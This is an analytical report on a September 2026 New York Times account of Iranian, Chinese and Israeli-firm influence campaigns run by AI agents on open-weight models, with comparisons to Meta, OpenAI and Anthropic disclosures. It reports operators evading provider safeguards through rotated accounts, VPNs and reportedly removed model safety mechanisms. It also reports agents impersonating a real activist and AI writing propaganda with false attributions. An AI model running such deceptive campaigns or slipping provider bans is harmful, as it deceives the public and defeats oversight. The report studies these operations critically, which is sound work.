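# The September 2026 New York Times report on AI-agent influence campaigns by Iran, China and Israeli firms

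## Influence operations, AI agents and open-weight models

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments and political movements run such operations, as do private firms that sell them as a service (influence-for-hire). Most use fake social media accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, gives the example of someone who sets up a hundred accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and uses them all to push the same political view for a week. Many real citizens may hold that view, but the operation is still deceptive because the hundred citizens are invented and nobody discloses who is paying for the accounts.

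On September 18, 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two private Israeli companies had used AI agents running on freely downloadable Chinese models in influence campaigns. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) summarized the report the next day. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, without a person directing each step. How much agents change influence operations depends on what the work consists of and who used to do it.

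### The work, stage by stage

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into ten phases, from acquiring accounts and premises to surviving a takedown. The scheme draws on casework by Meta's threat intelligence teams and is meant to cover hacking and fraud as well. As a result, some phases, such as breaking into other people's accounts, matter little to most influence operations, and writing has no phase of its own. For influence operations alone, seven stages are enough: planning, getting accounts, building personas, writing, posting and replying, coordinating, and measuring. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that targeted American audiences around the 2016 election, carried out most of these stages by hand.

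Planning means choosing an audience, a message and the timing. The agency prepared by studying American social media groups, tracking each group's size, how often it posted and how many comments its posts drew, according to a US Department of Justice account that Nimmo and Hutchins relay.

Influence operations also need accounts and the resources to support them. The agency rented offices in Saint Petersburg in 2013 and bought credit card and bank account numbers from online sellers. Other operators seem to buy accounts ready-made. Jacob Wallis, in the collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), describes 940 accounts that Twitter tied to the Chinese government in 2019. Some had earlier advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched at the same time to Chinese-language posts about the Hong Kong protests. Wallis's team supposed that a proxy for the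 government had bought them. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which the company believes someone was storing for later use.

A persona is the invented person a fake account claims to be. Someone has to supply a name, a face, a biography and, in careful operations, a matching presence on other sites. In 2020 the Internet Research Agency ran a fake news outlet, PeaceData, whose invented staff had job titles and computer-generated faces. PeaceData then recruited real freelance writers, who did not know whom they were working for, and paid them through PayPal. Nimmo and Hutchins classify hiring native-language writers as "evading detection", which seems right, since a foreign operator's own prose is a clue to the operation's origin.

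The effort that goes into posting varies widely. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion once carelessly put a blog about European politics on a forum for the civil service in Pakistan. Replying to strangers takes more effort, because someone has to read what they wrote. However, *Engaging with others*, a peer-reviewed study of the agency's English-language Twitter accounts from 2015 to 2017, found that contact with outsiders was central to how the network operated and key to introducing new accounts.

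Coordination keeps the accounts on the same message at the same time. Some groups have used shared spreadsheets for this, and others private chats. Coordination also leaves traces. The 940 Twitter accounts listed locations all over the world, but their posting followed Beijing working hours. Finally, somebody counts views, likes and followers and reports them to whoever is paying. These figures are suspect. Anthropic banned a Turkish firm whose platform for manipulating Malaysian politics showed millions of engagements for one official's account, but could not verify the numbers.

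Influence operations were partly automated long before language models. *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media* describes ordinary bots, which post automatically or like and retweet other people's posts. In 2018 a Mexican operator showed on video how a spreadsheet controlled automated activity on Twitter. In 2020 a cluster of probably automated accounts, all with cartoon cats as profile pictures, retweeted a video from the Chinese operation Spamouflage, but nobody outside the cluster did. Scripts like these could spread a message but not hold a conversation, so operators who also wanted plausible personas had to pay staff, sometimes many of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese effort against dissidents and critics that appeared to involve at least hundreds of workers, even though it used AI models.

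### What an agent adds

A chatbot returns text, and the user must copy and paste it, press any buttons and decide what to do next. A script can press buttons, but only the ones its programmer listed, in the order listed, and a redesigned web page can stop it.

An AI agent is software that runs a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation, such as the text of a web page. The model picks one action from those the software allows, such as following a link, typing text or running a search. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. The loop ends when the model reaches the goal or a limit on the number of steps.

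Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a study room at the public library for Thursday afternoon. The agent opens the library's site, finds the booking form and requests two o'clock. The site shows a notice that the room is taken at that hour. The agent reads the notice, finds that three o'clock is free, submits the form again and checks the confirmation page. A script written for two o'clock would have failed when the room was taken, and a chatbot would only have explained how to book. The agent chose every step towards the goal the person set. If it misreads the notice, all its later steps will be based on that mistake.

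The loop can outlast a single task if the software saves notes to a file and loads them at the next session. Anthropic found such a setup in an operation linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization. A shared agent kept files of approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. It could keep producing material without anyone steering individual sessions, but a human committee still had to approve the work.

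### Hosted models, open-weight models and who can see an operation

Every agent needs a model, and where the model runs affects who can control it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor its use and cut users off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights", which are the numbers that training produces). The press often calls such models "open-source", although strict definitions of that term require more than the weights. Neither kind is an agent by itself, because the agent's loop is separate software that can use either one.

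Developers commonly build in safeguards, meaning training and filters intended to make a model refuse harmful requests. A company that hosts a model may also catch an operation while the operators are still planning and writing, Anthropic notes, whereas a social media site usually notices it once the posts are circulating. But the company cannot follow the material once it leaves its system, and users find ways back in. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider can monitor its use or ban anyone.

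Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes influence operations under a rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. The rule concerns behavior, not content. One network that Meta removed in 2026 had used fake accounts to promote genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential envoy. The rule also applies whether a person or a model wrote the posts. Every network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form that the company could identify, and Meta still found them through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

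### A ladder of autonomy

"AI-run" can mean almost anything from a machine-translated slogan to a campaign that no person operates. An operation's autonomy is better described by which stages run without a person deciding or approving each step. This gives four levels of autonomy.

1. AI writes content, and people do the rest. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed, ChatGPT's main job was to write posts promoting a supposed expert body called the International Burke Institute. The institute's website owed nothing to ChatGPT: of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled there, 34 were copies of other people's work.
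2. AI runs some stages. The Bangladeshi operator had a program that asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 prompts for pictures. The results went through cloud folders to become audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube. Anthropic calls this semi-autonomous.
3. AI runs every stage under human goals. A person names the audience and the aim; agents get the accounts, invent the personas, write, post, reply, coordinate and count.
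4. AI also sets the goals. No person chose the campaign's purpose.

The second rung covers a wide range of systems. The Bangladeshi program followed a fixed routine, so it was automation that used a model and hardly an agent in the sense of the library example. An agent that read replies and decided which to answer would be on the same rung if people handled the other stages. Knowing an operation's rung is therefore of little use without also knowing which stages the AI ran.

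The strongest reading of the September 2026 report would place the campaigns on the third rung. A month earlier, Meta had written that it had not yet seen threat actors deploy agents extensively at scale, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented full automation. The two accounts can both be true, since a few campaigns don't amount to extensive deployment at scale, but they suggest different levels of automation.

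The evidence for high autonomy is firmer in hacking than in influence operations. Anthropic describes groups of agents that broke into several victims' systems in parallel, for hours or days, with minimal supervision. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. If influence operations develop the same way, people would probably still plan the campaigns and measure their effects after agents take over the steps in between. As for the fourth rung, people chose the aims in all nine influence operations in Anthropic's report.

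More autonomous operations are not necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reports, a person directed every step. Autonomy lowers the cost of an operation and raises its speed and volume, but the harm also depends on other factors.

### The Breakout Scale

An operation's spread needs to be measured separately. *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper by Nimmo, sorts operations by whether they stay on one platform and whether they stay in one community, meaning a group of like-minded people who share a source of news or other content.

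| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities across several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its material |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

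Anthropic put a Kenyan operation in Category One. Its operator had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The tweets never spread beyond a circle of fake accounts and local influencers.

For years, Secondary Infektion planted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums to almost no response, which put it in Category Two. In 2019 it leaked papers on trade between the United States and Britain. It reached Category Five, at the high end of the scale, because Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented the papers to the public weeks before a general election. OpenAI found a similar effect of prominence, on a smaller scale, with AI-written posts. Some posts from a single batch drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the posting account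 appeared to matter more than the use of AI.

The scale measures potential impact. Nimmo makes this explicit in a later essay in the collection by Jackson and colleagues, arguing that an operation nobody sees has failed, but being seen does not mean an operation has succeeded. More recently, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but fits poorly when the operator wants to build relationships.

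Two of Anthropic's cases, both Category Two, support the objection. A French advertising agency filled about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles that drew little visible response. The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin used an agent to imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an agent.

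Reach, the number of real people who saw or followed the content, is different from effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only a change in behavior counts as an effect, and that measuring it requires estimating what people would probably have done without the operation.

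## What the New York Times reported, and on whose word

This account of the New York Times article of September 18, 2026 relies on other outlets' coverage, published within two days in English, Hebrew, Arabic, Turkish and Russian. The outlets agree on the outline but differ on important details. *China, Iran and Israel Allegedly Ran Influence Campaigns on Social Media with AI*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, attributes the story to security researchers and anonymous US officials. They are the only sources for most of the claims, but one of the Israeli firms spoke on the record, and Meta had published a report in August that covers some of the same material.

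### The claims and who stood behind them

Officials and researchers told the newspaper that hundreds of agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and used them to post misleading material about politics and current events. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports hundreds of agents and thousands of fake accounts in its text, but "thousands of autonomous bots" in the line under the headline. Hundreds of agents could run thousands of accounts, but thousands of bots would mean more agents than the text reports. The coverage gives a number of accounts for only one campaign, that of the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, and some outlets put it at about 1,000 while others report "thousands".

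IntelEye, a company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, told the Times that it had worked with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. This is the only on-the-record confirmation of the claim that the models were Chinese and open-weight. The Jerusalem Post and Anadolu name no model for the Iranian or Chinese campaigns. Fialkov (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's AI Agents*, an article in the Israeli technology trade press, that all the campaigns ran on DeepSeek. Fialkov seems to have applied a detail from one campaign to the others, though the Times may have named the model in a passage that other outlets left out.

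The officials also said that someone had tampered with the safeguards, but news outlets describe this differently. *US Intelligence Dismantles an Iranian Network of "AI Agents" on Social Media* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates newspaper Al Bayan, limits the claim to "a number of cases". Adelson (2026), in *Especially Disturbing and Dangerous*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, reports without that limit that the operators removed the safety mechanisms. IsraelInfo's Russian-language *NYT: China, Iran and Israel Are Building Autonomous Armies of Bots* says that the agents had no barriers against illegal acts. The Jerusalem Post writes of agents evading safeguards "designed to verify users", which sounds like getting past a social media site's sign-up check rather than altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, spoke of testing "models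 with insufficient safeguards". If that describes DeepSeek, there may have been few safeguards to remove.

According to The Express Tribune, US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed actors. None of the coverage explains "state-backed", which could mean a government office that runs the accounts itself or a contractor that takes government money and makes its own decisions.

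The New York Times based its account of IntelEye on two people familiar with the Israeli campaigns. Anadolu notes that the article did not give their jobs or countries. That sourcing is thin, but Sellek confirmed for the company that agents had controlled the accounts. He disputed only the purpose, which he described as defensive research. His confirmation gives readers more reason to accept this attribution than any other in the article.

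A published document partly supports the claim about Iran. The Times reported that nearly 80,000 people followed accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and tagged journalists and politicians. Three weeks earlier, Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that Meta had removed an Iran-linked network that also posted memes and tagged journalists and politicians, and that had roughly 79,400 followers on Instagram. The two are very probably the same network. Meta's record supports the link to Iran and the size of the following, but neither figure shows that AI agents ran the accounts.

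As far as the coverage shows, the claim about China has no comparable support and rests entirely on what officials told the newspaper. Al Bayan reports that US officials said China had tested the same methods, and Anadolu says the Times article included no details of the campaign's scope.

Security researchers described the campaigns as still relatively primitive. According to the Express Tribune, they considered them significant anyway because publicly available AI had automated work that used to need many people. Their description of the campaigns as primitive deserves some weight, since people warning of a new danger have little reason to understate it. Sellek also said that the comments IntelEye's agents left to boost engagement were not very successful, but IntelEye denies meddling in an election and so benefits if people believe it achieved little.

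Two outside experts spoke under their own names. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected agent-led campaigns to become more common and said agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution discussed developers' weaker control over open-weight models. Both were describing the technology in general, and no outlet reports that either had examined the accounts, so their remarks make the story plausible but add no evidence for it.

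The Jerusalem Post also cites Meta's August report, which described bad actors' embedding of AI in systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention" as a "technically significant development". This is close to the officials' claim, but given Meta's caveat in the same report about deployment at scale, it is better evidence of the trend the story describes than of its extent.

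### What unnamed officials can establish

An official with access to intelligence may know things that no outsider can, for example from intercepted messages, a hacked computer, or data that a social media company shared privately. The reporters know who their sources are and can judge whether they were in a position to know. The article is therefore good evidence that people in the US government believed these campaigns were real and took them seriously enough to investigate.

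The report is weaker evidence that the officials were right. Readers cannot tell how many officials spoke, or whether they had seen the underlying material or only a summary. Several officials who agree may all have read the same assessment, which would make them effectively one source. American intelligence agencies usually attach a level of confidence to their judgments, but the coverage doesn't include any. The officials also work for a government that competes with China in AI, and a story about the dangers of freely downloadable Chinese models suits its interests. This doesn't mean the officials are wrong, but readers have no way to correct for it.

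Investigators can also establish who runs an account more easily than whether its AI agent acts without supervision. If a fake account posts forty comments in a day, an investigator at a social media company can see when the comments appeared, what device or software sent them, and which other accounts behaved the same way, but not whether a person read them before they went out. An unsupervised agent can leave much the same traces as one whose operator approves a batch every morning. The agent's own logs would show which it was, but if the model is open-weight, the operator may be the only one who has them.

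The coverage does not say whether the officials had access to the operators' systems or inferred the lack of human involvement from how the accounts behaved. Logs from inside the operation would come close to proof, while behavior alone would support an educated guess. The source of their conclusion is the most important missing detail for judging how much of the operation the agents ran.

The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Sellek, IntelEye bought its accounts and then handed control of them to the agents. Anadolu reports that the agents created the accounts. If Sellek is right, people carried out one of the stages that the officials listed as automated, in the only campaign whose operator has described it. The officials' general claim may still hold for Iran and China.

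As far as the coverage shows, neither the officials nor the newspaper published a list of the accounts, the method of attribution, or technical indicators, such as internet addresses and domain names, that help other investigators find the same operators. Meta's announcement of an earlier Iranian network, as reported by The Record, was more specific. Meta removed about 300 accounts and pages. About 41,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas, which drew minimal engagement from real users. The operation started on X in 2024 and reached Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Meta detected it through coordinated behavior across the accounts and links to Iranian operations it already knew about.

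Readers still have to take Meta's word for those links. But another research group could look for the same network on X, check the dates against its own data, and object if they did not match. The officials' account of the Chinese campaign contains no comparable details for researchers to check.

### How the claim of novelty grew

The Express Tribune, which ran Anadolu's English text, has the most carefully worded version. It reports that officials and researchers call the activity "among the first known cases" in which agents powered by Chinese models handled nearly the entire process of an influence campaign. "Among" allows for other cases, "known" allows for undiscovered ones, and "nearly" leaves some of the work to people. An earlier campaign run on an American model would not contradict the claim, which covers only agents powered by Chinese models.

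Other outlets kept only some of these qualifications. Adelson covered the story twice on September 18, first in a ynet news flash, *New York Times: Iran, China and Private Companies from Israel Operate "Bot Armies"* (2026), and less than an hour later in the longer article.

| Outlet | Published | How new | How autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelson's news flash | September 18, 15:20 UTC | A "worrying breakthrough" | Entirely independent, without any human touch |
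| Adelson's longer article | September 18, 16:14 UTC | For the first time | Fully autonomous, with no need of a human operator; also "almost" without human touch |
| IsraelInfo | September 18, 17:57 UTC | First experiments | Almost without human intervention |
| Al Bayan | September 18, 19:04 UTC | A new development | Multiple parts of a campaign |
| The Jerusalem Post | September 19 | One of the first times; "first-of-their-kind" in the headline | Every stage |
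| The Express Tribune | September 19 | Among the first known cases | Nearly the entire process |
| Anadolu Ajansı | September 19 | For the first time | Nearly all stages |

The claim became stronger when writers shortened it, rather than steadily as it passed from one outlet to the next. The boldest wording was also the earliest. Adelson's flash, a single paragraph, leaves out the researchers' view that the campaigns were crude. The longer article first says that the new bot armies no longer need a human operator in the background, but the next sentence says that they work "almost" without human touch, which allows for some human involvement. Anadolu's English text has "among the first known cases", while its Turkish text simply says that it happened for the first time.

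People retelling a story are more likely to drop a qualification than to invent one. This suggests that "among the first" and "nearly" probably come from the Times, and that "fully autonomous" is more likely to be a retelling. It is harder to tell where the Jerusalem Post's "every stage" came from, because the Post attributes it to US officials and uses it alongside the more careful "one of the first times".

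The stages that the outlets list narrow the disagreement. The Jerusalem Post's "every stage" runs from creating fake accounts to coordinating messages. Al Bayan lists creating accounts, producing content, publishing it and interacting with other users. Neither list includes planning the campaign or measuring its results, so even the broad version of the claim allows for people choosing the audience and the message and later judging whether the campaign had worked. That would put the campaigns just short of the third rung of the ladder of autonomy, where agents also measure the results, and well below what "no human operator" describes.

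Some headlines also misstated who had done what. IsraelInfo's headline describes Israel itself as building bot armies, although the article attributes the Israeli experiments to commercial companies unconnected to the state. Anadolu's headline likewise lists Israel alongside China and Iran, but its article attributes both Israeli campaigns to private firms. Al Bayan's headline announced that US intelligence had dismantled the Iranian network, but its article describes no such action. *The New Bot Army* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, correctly refers to Israeli companies in its headline, but calls all the campaigns "autonomous" without qualification, which suggests that the bots ran without human help.

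### Denials, corrections and later reporting

The only denial in the coverage is from IntelEye. "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," Sellek told the Times. Walla put the denial directly under a headline that included the company's work among the campaigns. Anadolu and Al Bayan quote no response from Tehran or Beijing, and Beijing does not appear to have replied publicly since. All of the coverage dates from September 18 to 20, so it doesn't show whether the Times has since changed its wording.

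On October 8, OpenAI exposed another Iranian operation, which it calls "Bogus Bylines" and which planted articles and posted comments in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes it alongside a Russian operation. This case is separate from the campaigns in the Times article, which ran on open-weight models, whereas OpenAI reports on the use of its own hosted models. The disclosure is further evidence that Iranian operators use AI, but it cannot show whether agents ran the accounts that the officials had described three weeks earlier.

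## The Iranian campaign and Meta's takedown record

The Iranian campaign is the easiest of the four in the Times article to check, because three weeks earlier Meta had published its own account of what looks like the same network. The two accounts agree on whom the operators impersonated, what they posted and how many followers they had. But the officials told the newspaper that AI agents did nearly all the work, and Meta doesn't mention any agents.

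### Two descriptions of what is probably one network

In the Times article, the invented Americans shared memes, tagged public figures and, according to The Express Tribune, criticized the Republican Party. Al Bayan, which has the fullest account of the Iranian campaign, says the officials and researchers found it the most worrying of the campaigns they described.

Meta describes the Iranian campaign in two paragraphs, as the last case study on coordinated inauthentic behavior in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*. The report came out in August 2026 and, despite its title, mostly covers the first half of the year. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Their operators had connected only through proxy or hosting services in the United States and Canada, so their traffic seemed to come from North America.

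| | The Times report, as other outlets relayed it | Meta's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
| Content | Memes and views against the Republican Party | Memes and anti-Republican views, plus posts on immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict |
| Contact with real people | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians to propose collaborations |
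| Following | Nearly 80,000 people | About 79,400 accounts |
| Period | First half of 2026 | Mainly the first half of 2026 |
| Size | Hundreds of agents across all the campaigns | 35 accounts |
| Role of AI | Agents did nearly all the work | AI generated some of the content |

None of the coverage identifies the campaign with Meta's network, so treating them as one is an inference. Several of the matches are weak evidence because other Iranian operations share them. Iranian operators often pose as locals. Euronews' *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (2026) covers another case, and an Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 also posed as Americans and tagged real people. A different Iranian network in the August report had a similar following, about 77,200 on Instagram, though it targeted Azerbaijan.

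The combination is much harder to explain as coincidence. Meta has counted 41 Iranian networks since it began reporting on them in 2017, or four to five a year. The August report lists three, and only one of them targeted the United States. A second Iranian network could have had the same politics, the same habit of tagging journalists and about the same number of followers in the same six months, but that is unlikely.

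If there was only one network, the newspaper's follower figure probably came from Meta. The company told Axios that it had shared information about the operation with US law enforcement, and its report was already public when the Times article appeared. The two figures therefore shouldn't be treated as independent measurements. The Express Tribune also changed the figure's meaning by referring to people, whereas Meta counted accounts, some of which may be fake.

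### The missing agents

Meta writes that the Iranian network's "network operators" hid their location, posed as Americans and produced and amplified content. This wording doesn't rule out agents, because Meta uses the same phrase about an Israeli network in which it did find automated accounts. The lack of any mention of automation is stronger evidence against them. In the same case studies, Meta notes that the Israeli network mass-produced comments with AI and that part of a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria showed signs of scripting, so it would be odd to leave automation out of a case in which software ran every account. But Meta also writes that it disrupted "multiple networks" that were experimenting with automated production and distribution. It gives only the Israeli one as an example, so the Iranian network could be another.

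The small share of AI-generated content also doesn't show whether agents ran the accounts, because an agent could run a meme account by finding popular memes and reposting them.

The size of the network is harder to reconcile with the officials' account. If each of the 35 accounts had posted three times a day, the network would have produced 105 posts a day. A few people with a good supply of memes could manage that without agents, though an operator might still use them.

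One explanation is that the officials saw evidence that Meta did not publish. An intelligence agency that had broken into the operators' computers could have read any agent's logs, which Meta cannot see. Meta also knew more than it put in its report. Axios, which got the story from Meta, is the only source to mention that the operators sent direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets. But although Axios called the campaign an "AI operation", it mentions AI only as a way of making content and judges the tactics not especially novel. Meta calls agents a "qualitative shift" in its report and says its defenses must be ready for them, so it would probably have mentioned agents if it had found them here. Any evidence of them therefore more likely came from intelligence, and none of it is public.

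The officials may also have been counting accounts on X and TikTok, which Meta's takedown would not have covered. However, Meta notes activity on other platforms in its two other Iranian cases in August but not in this one. Instagram alone also accounts for about 79,400 of the "nearly 80,000" followers, so either the newspaper's figure left out the other platforms or the accounts there had almost no followers. Hundreds of agents could have been active on X without followers, but that would make the campaign larger without giving it more reach.

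If the officials were describing a different network altogether, the mismatch disappears, but all the matching details become coincidences.

The remaining possibility is overstatement, which could have happened without bad faith. The claim that hundreds of agents handled nearly every stage describes the campaigns as a group, and only IntelEye has confirmed using agents. An official or reporter summarizing four campaigns could easily have attributed to all of them a feature that was clearest in one.

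The most likely answer combines two of these explanations: the network is the same, agents did some work that Meta could not see or did not think worth reporting, and the summary exaggerated that work. The published evidence alone puts the network at the lowest level of autonomy, where AI only supplies content, and any higher placement relies on the unnamed officials.

Outside researchers may be able to better judge whether the accounts were automated, because Meta gives vetted researchers access to the formerly public posts of networks it has removed. If those posts show accounts answering strangers within seconds at all hours, automation becomes much more likely. Regular gaps at night and on Iranian holidays would suggest that people ran the accounts, though an operator can program an agent to post only during working hours.

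### What the followers amount to

The 31 Instagram accounts had 79,400 followers, or about 2,560 each. This average is a minimum, because Meta counts a person who followed several of the accounts only once. The followers may not have been spread evenly, since Axios ties them to the meme accounts in particular. If only ten of the 31 were meme accounts, those would have averaged nearly 8,000 followers each, while the personas who managed them had few or none.

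Other Iranian networks that Meta disclosed in 2026 had much smaller followings for their size.

| Main target | Disclosed | Instagram accounts | Instagram followers | Followers per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March | 294 | 41,000 | 140 |
| Nigeria and South Africa | August | 11 | 4,200 | 380 |
| Azerbaijan | August | 96 | 77,200 | 800 |
| United States (the meme network) | August | 31 | 79,400 | 2,560 |

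The network disclosed in March is the best comparison, since it had the same target. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says its operators divided the accounts into "creators" and "amplifiers". The creators had jobs, interests and life stories. One posed as an American political scientist with a PhD and another as an Albanian satirical cartoonist, and they used several AI-generated profile pictures to look more credible. They reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian voices and tagged them, probably hoping for a repost. The amplifiers then liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular, but real users hardly responded.

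That network had more than nine times as many Instagram accounts as the meme network but about half as many followers. Meta caught it before it had time to build an audience, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Even so, it suggests that multiplying accounts, which agents make easy, is a poor way to win followers. The memes themselves probably mattered more than the number of accounts.

Iran was already good at memes. In *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Jessica Brandt (2026), who used to lead the US intelligence community's work on foreign influence, describes how Iranian officials openly mocked the United States during the war that began in February. When President Trump demanded that Tehran open the Strait of Hormuz, Tehran replied that it had lost the keys. Brandt also describes satirical memes and AI-generated videos meant to make military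 action less popular. The covert accounts could use similar humor while hiding its origin.

Meta rated the meme network's reach as "moderate", and a spokesperson told Axios that engagement was "meaningful but limited". State-backed campaigns usually achieve less, so Axios considered the network's following notable. But none of the operators' requests for collaboration succeeded. The published evidence supports Category One or Two on the Breakout Scale, since the network is reported to have been on Instagram and Facebook, with no reported pickup by the press or prominent people.

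The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October got further with the press than the meme network did by using fewer personas. InternetUA's *Iran Uses AI to Discredit the US* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Radio Svoboda, reports that the operation used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen online outlets. One of the seven, supposedly an American freelancer, published dozens of pieces against the war. The outlets were small or medium-sized, but their editors accepted the work, unlike the politicians and newsrooms that the meme network approached.

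### Who did the work in Iran's other operations

One Iranian episode in Meta's reports fits the officials' description better than the meme network does. After Meta removed the "creators" and "amplifiers", the same people returned with hastily made accounts that did almost nothing but comment. Some tried to take over conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. Others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive, probably in reserve. Meta describes this as a shift to speed and volume. Shallow comments from many accounts are easy to automate, but Meta doesn't mention agents here either, and the activity of people working in a hurry would look much the same. Meta doesn't link the reserve accounts to the beginnings of the meme network, and it writes that it removed the returning accounts.

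In the other cases, the evidence suggests human staff. The network in the August report that targeted Azerbaijan ran separate media brands, each on a single topic, such as religion or criticism of the European Union. It kept the operators and devices for each brand strictly apart, so that one careless worker wouldn't expose the rest. Meta linked the network to Azerbaijani individuals in Iran, who would not have needed a model to write their own language. They used AI for images and for videos with invented characters. The African network was similarly careful with its personas, who included nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates. Their profile pictures were photographs of local people overlaid with activist symbols.

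An older network aimed at Azerbaijan was far larger. It had 367 Facebook accounts, 360 Instagram accounts and three pages, according to Meta's March report as cited in *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* (Novruz, 2026). Iranian operators could build networks of more than 700 accounts before anyone reported that they used agents, so a large number of accounts is weak evidence of agents.

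None of this identifies who in Iran ran the meme accounts. Meta linked them only to "actors in Iran," so the claim that the state backed them comes from the officials.

Anthropic linked three Iranian Claude accounts that it banned to specific institutions, because the users named their locations, employers and roles in conversation and produced documents with their institutions' names in the footer. Claude is not available in Iran, so they had signed up through VPNs and with foreign phone numbers. One user worked for or within the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry. The other two were tied to the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province and to the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

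These users wanted Claude mainly for office work. It produced operating manuals, systems of personas, schedules for amplifying posts, and databases of targets that named foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures. It also turned government intelligence bulletins into material in six languages, with 20 planned. During the war, one campaign falsely attributed claims to research institutions such as RAND and Brookings. Anthropic estimates that this output would otherwise have required a fully staffed program office.

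Much of the distribution still depended on people. The propaganda office in Khorasan Razavi ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad, whose leaders operated a content factory called Manjanegh, or Catapult. Dozens of activists there rewrote the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. Paid campaigns then spread the results across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. In the campaigns described in the Times article, by contrast, agents supposedly did the posting and people at most set the aims. Anthropic does not connect these institutions to the meme accounts, and another Iranian body may well have been further ahead. Still, some state institutions with access to a capable model used it to plan and write, and left much of the rest to staff.

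Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because channels aligned with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps carried its content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform, and elsewhere. The rating shows that the material spread across platforms, but those channels were already sympathetic, so it gives little indication of whether the material reached anyone who disagreed.

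Tehran does not appear to have replied publicly to the Times article or to Meta's August report. In June, it rejected a broader accusation of "state threat activity" made in a joint statement by 23 countries. A deputy foreign minister called the statement's contents "political, unsubstantiated and totally unfounded allegations", according to Press TV's *US-led bloc has no standing to accuse Iran of 'state threat activity'* (2026).

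## The Chinese campaign and earlier evidence of automated Chinese propaganda

The Chinese campaign is probably the least documented of the four. Unlike the Iranian campaign, it has no takedown record to compare with the officials' description. Several outlets named China in their headlines, but nearly everything they reported applies to the campaigns as a group.

| | The Chinese campaign | The campaigns as a group |
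|---|---|---|
| Audience | Not reported | Differs by campaign |
| Topics | Not reported | Politics and current events |
| Platforms | Not reported | Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok |
| Size | Not reported | Hundreds of agents |
| Model | Not reported | Freely available Chinese models |
| Period | Not reported | "Recent months" |
| Role of agents | China "tested" the same methods | Nearly the entire process |
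| Followers or views | Not reported | No total reported |

Al Bayan's word "tested" could mean that China ran a trial rather than a full campaign, but it is one verb in an Arabic paraphrase of an English article, and Al Bayan also calls the Iranian campaign an experiment. Adelson writes that officials in Washington feared the technology would be used to sway Americans before the November midterms, but that fear about future use doesn't establish that the Chinese campaign targeted Americans.

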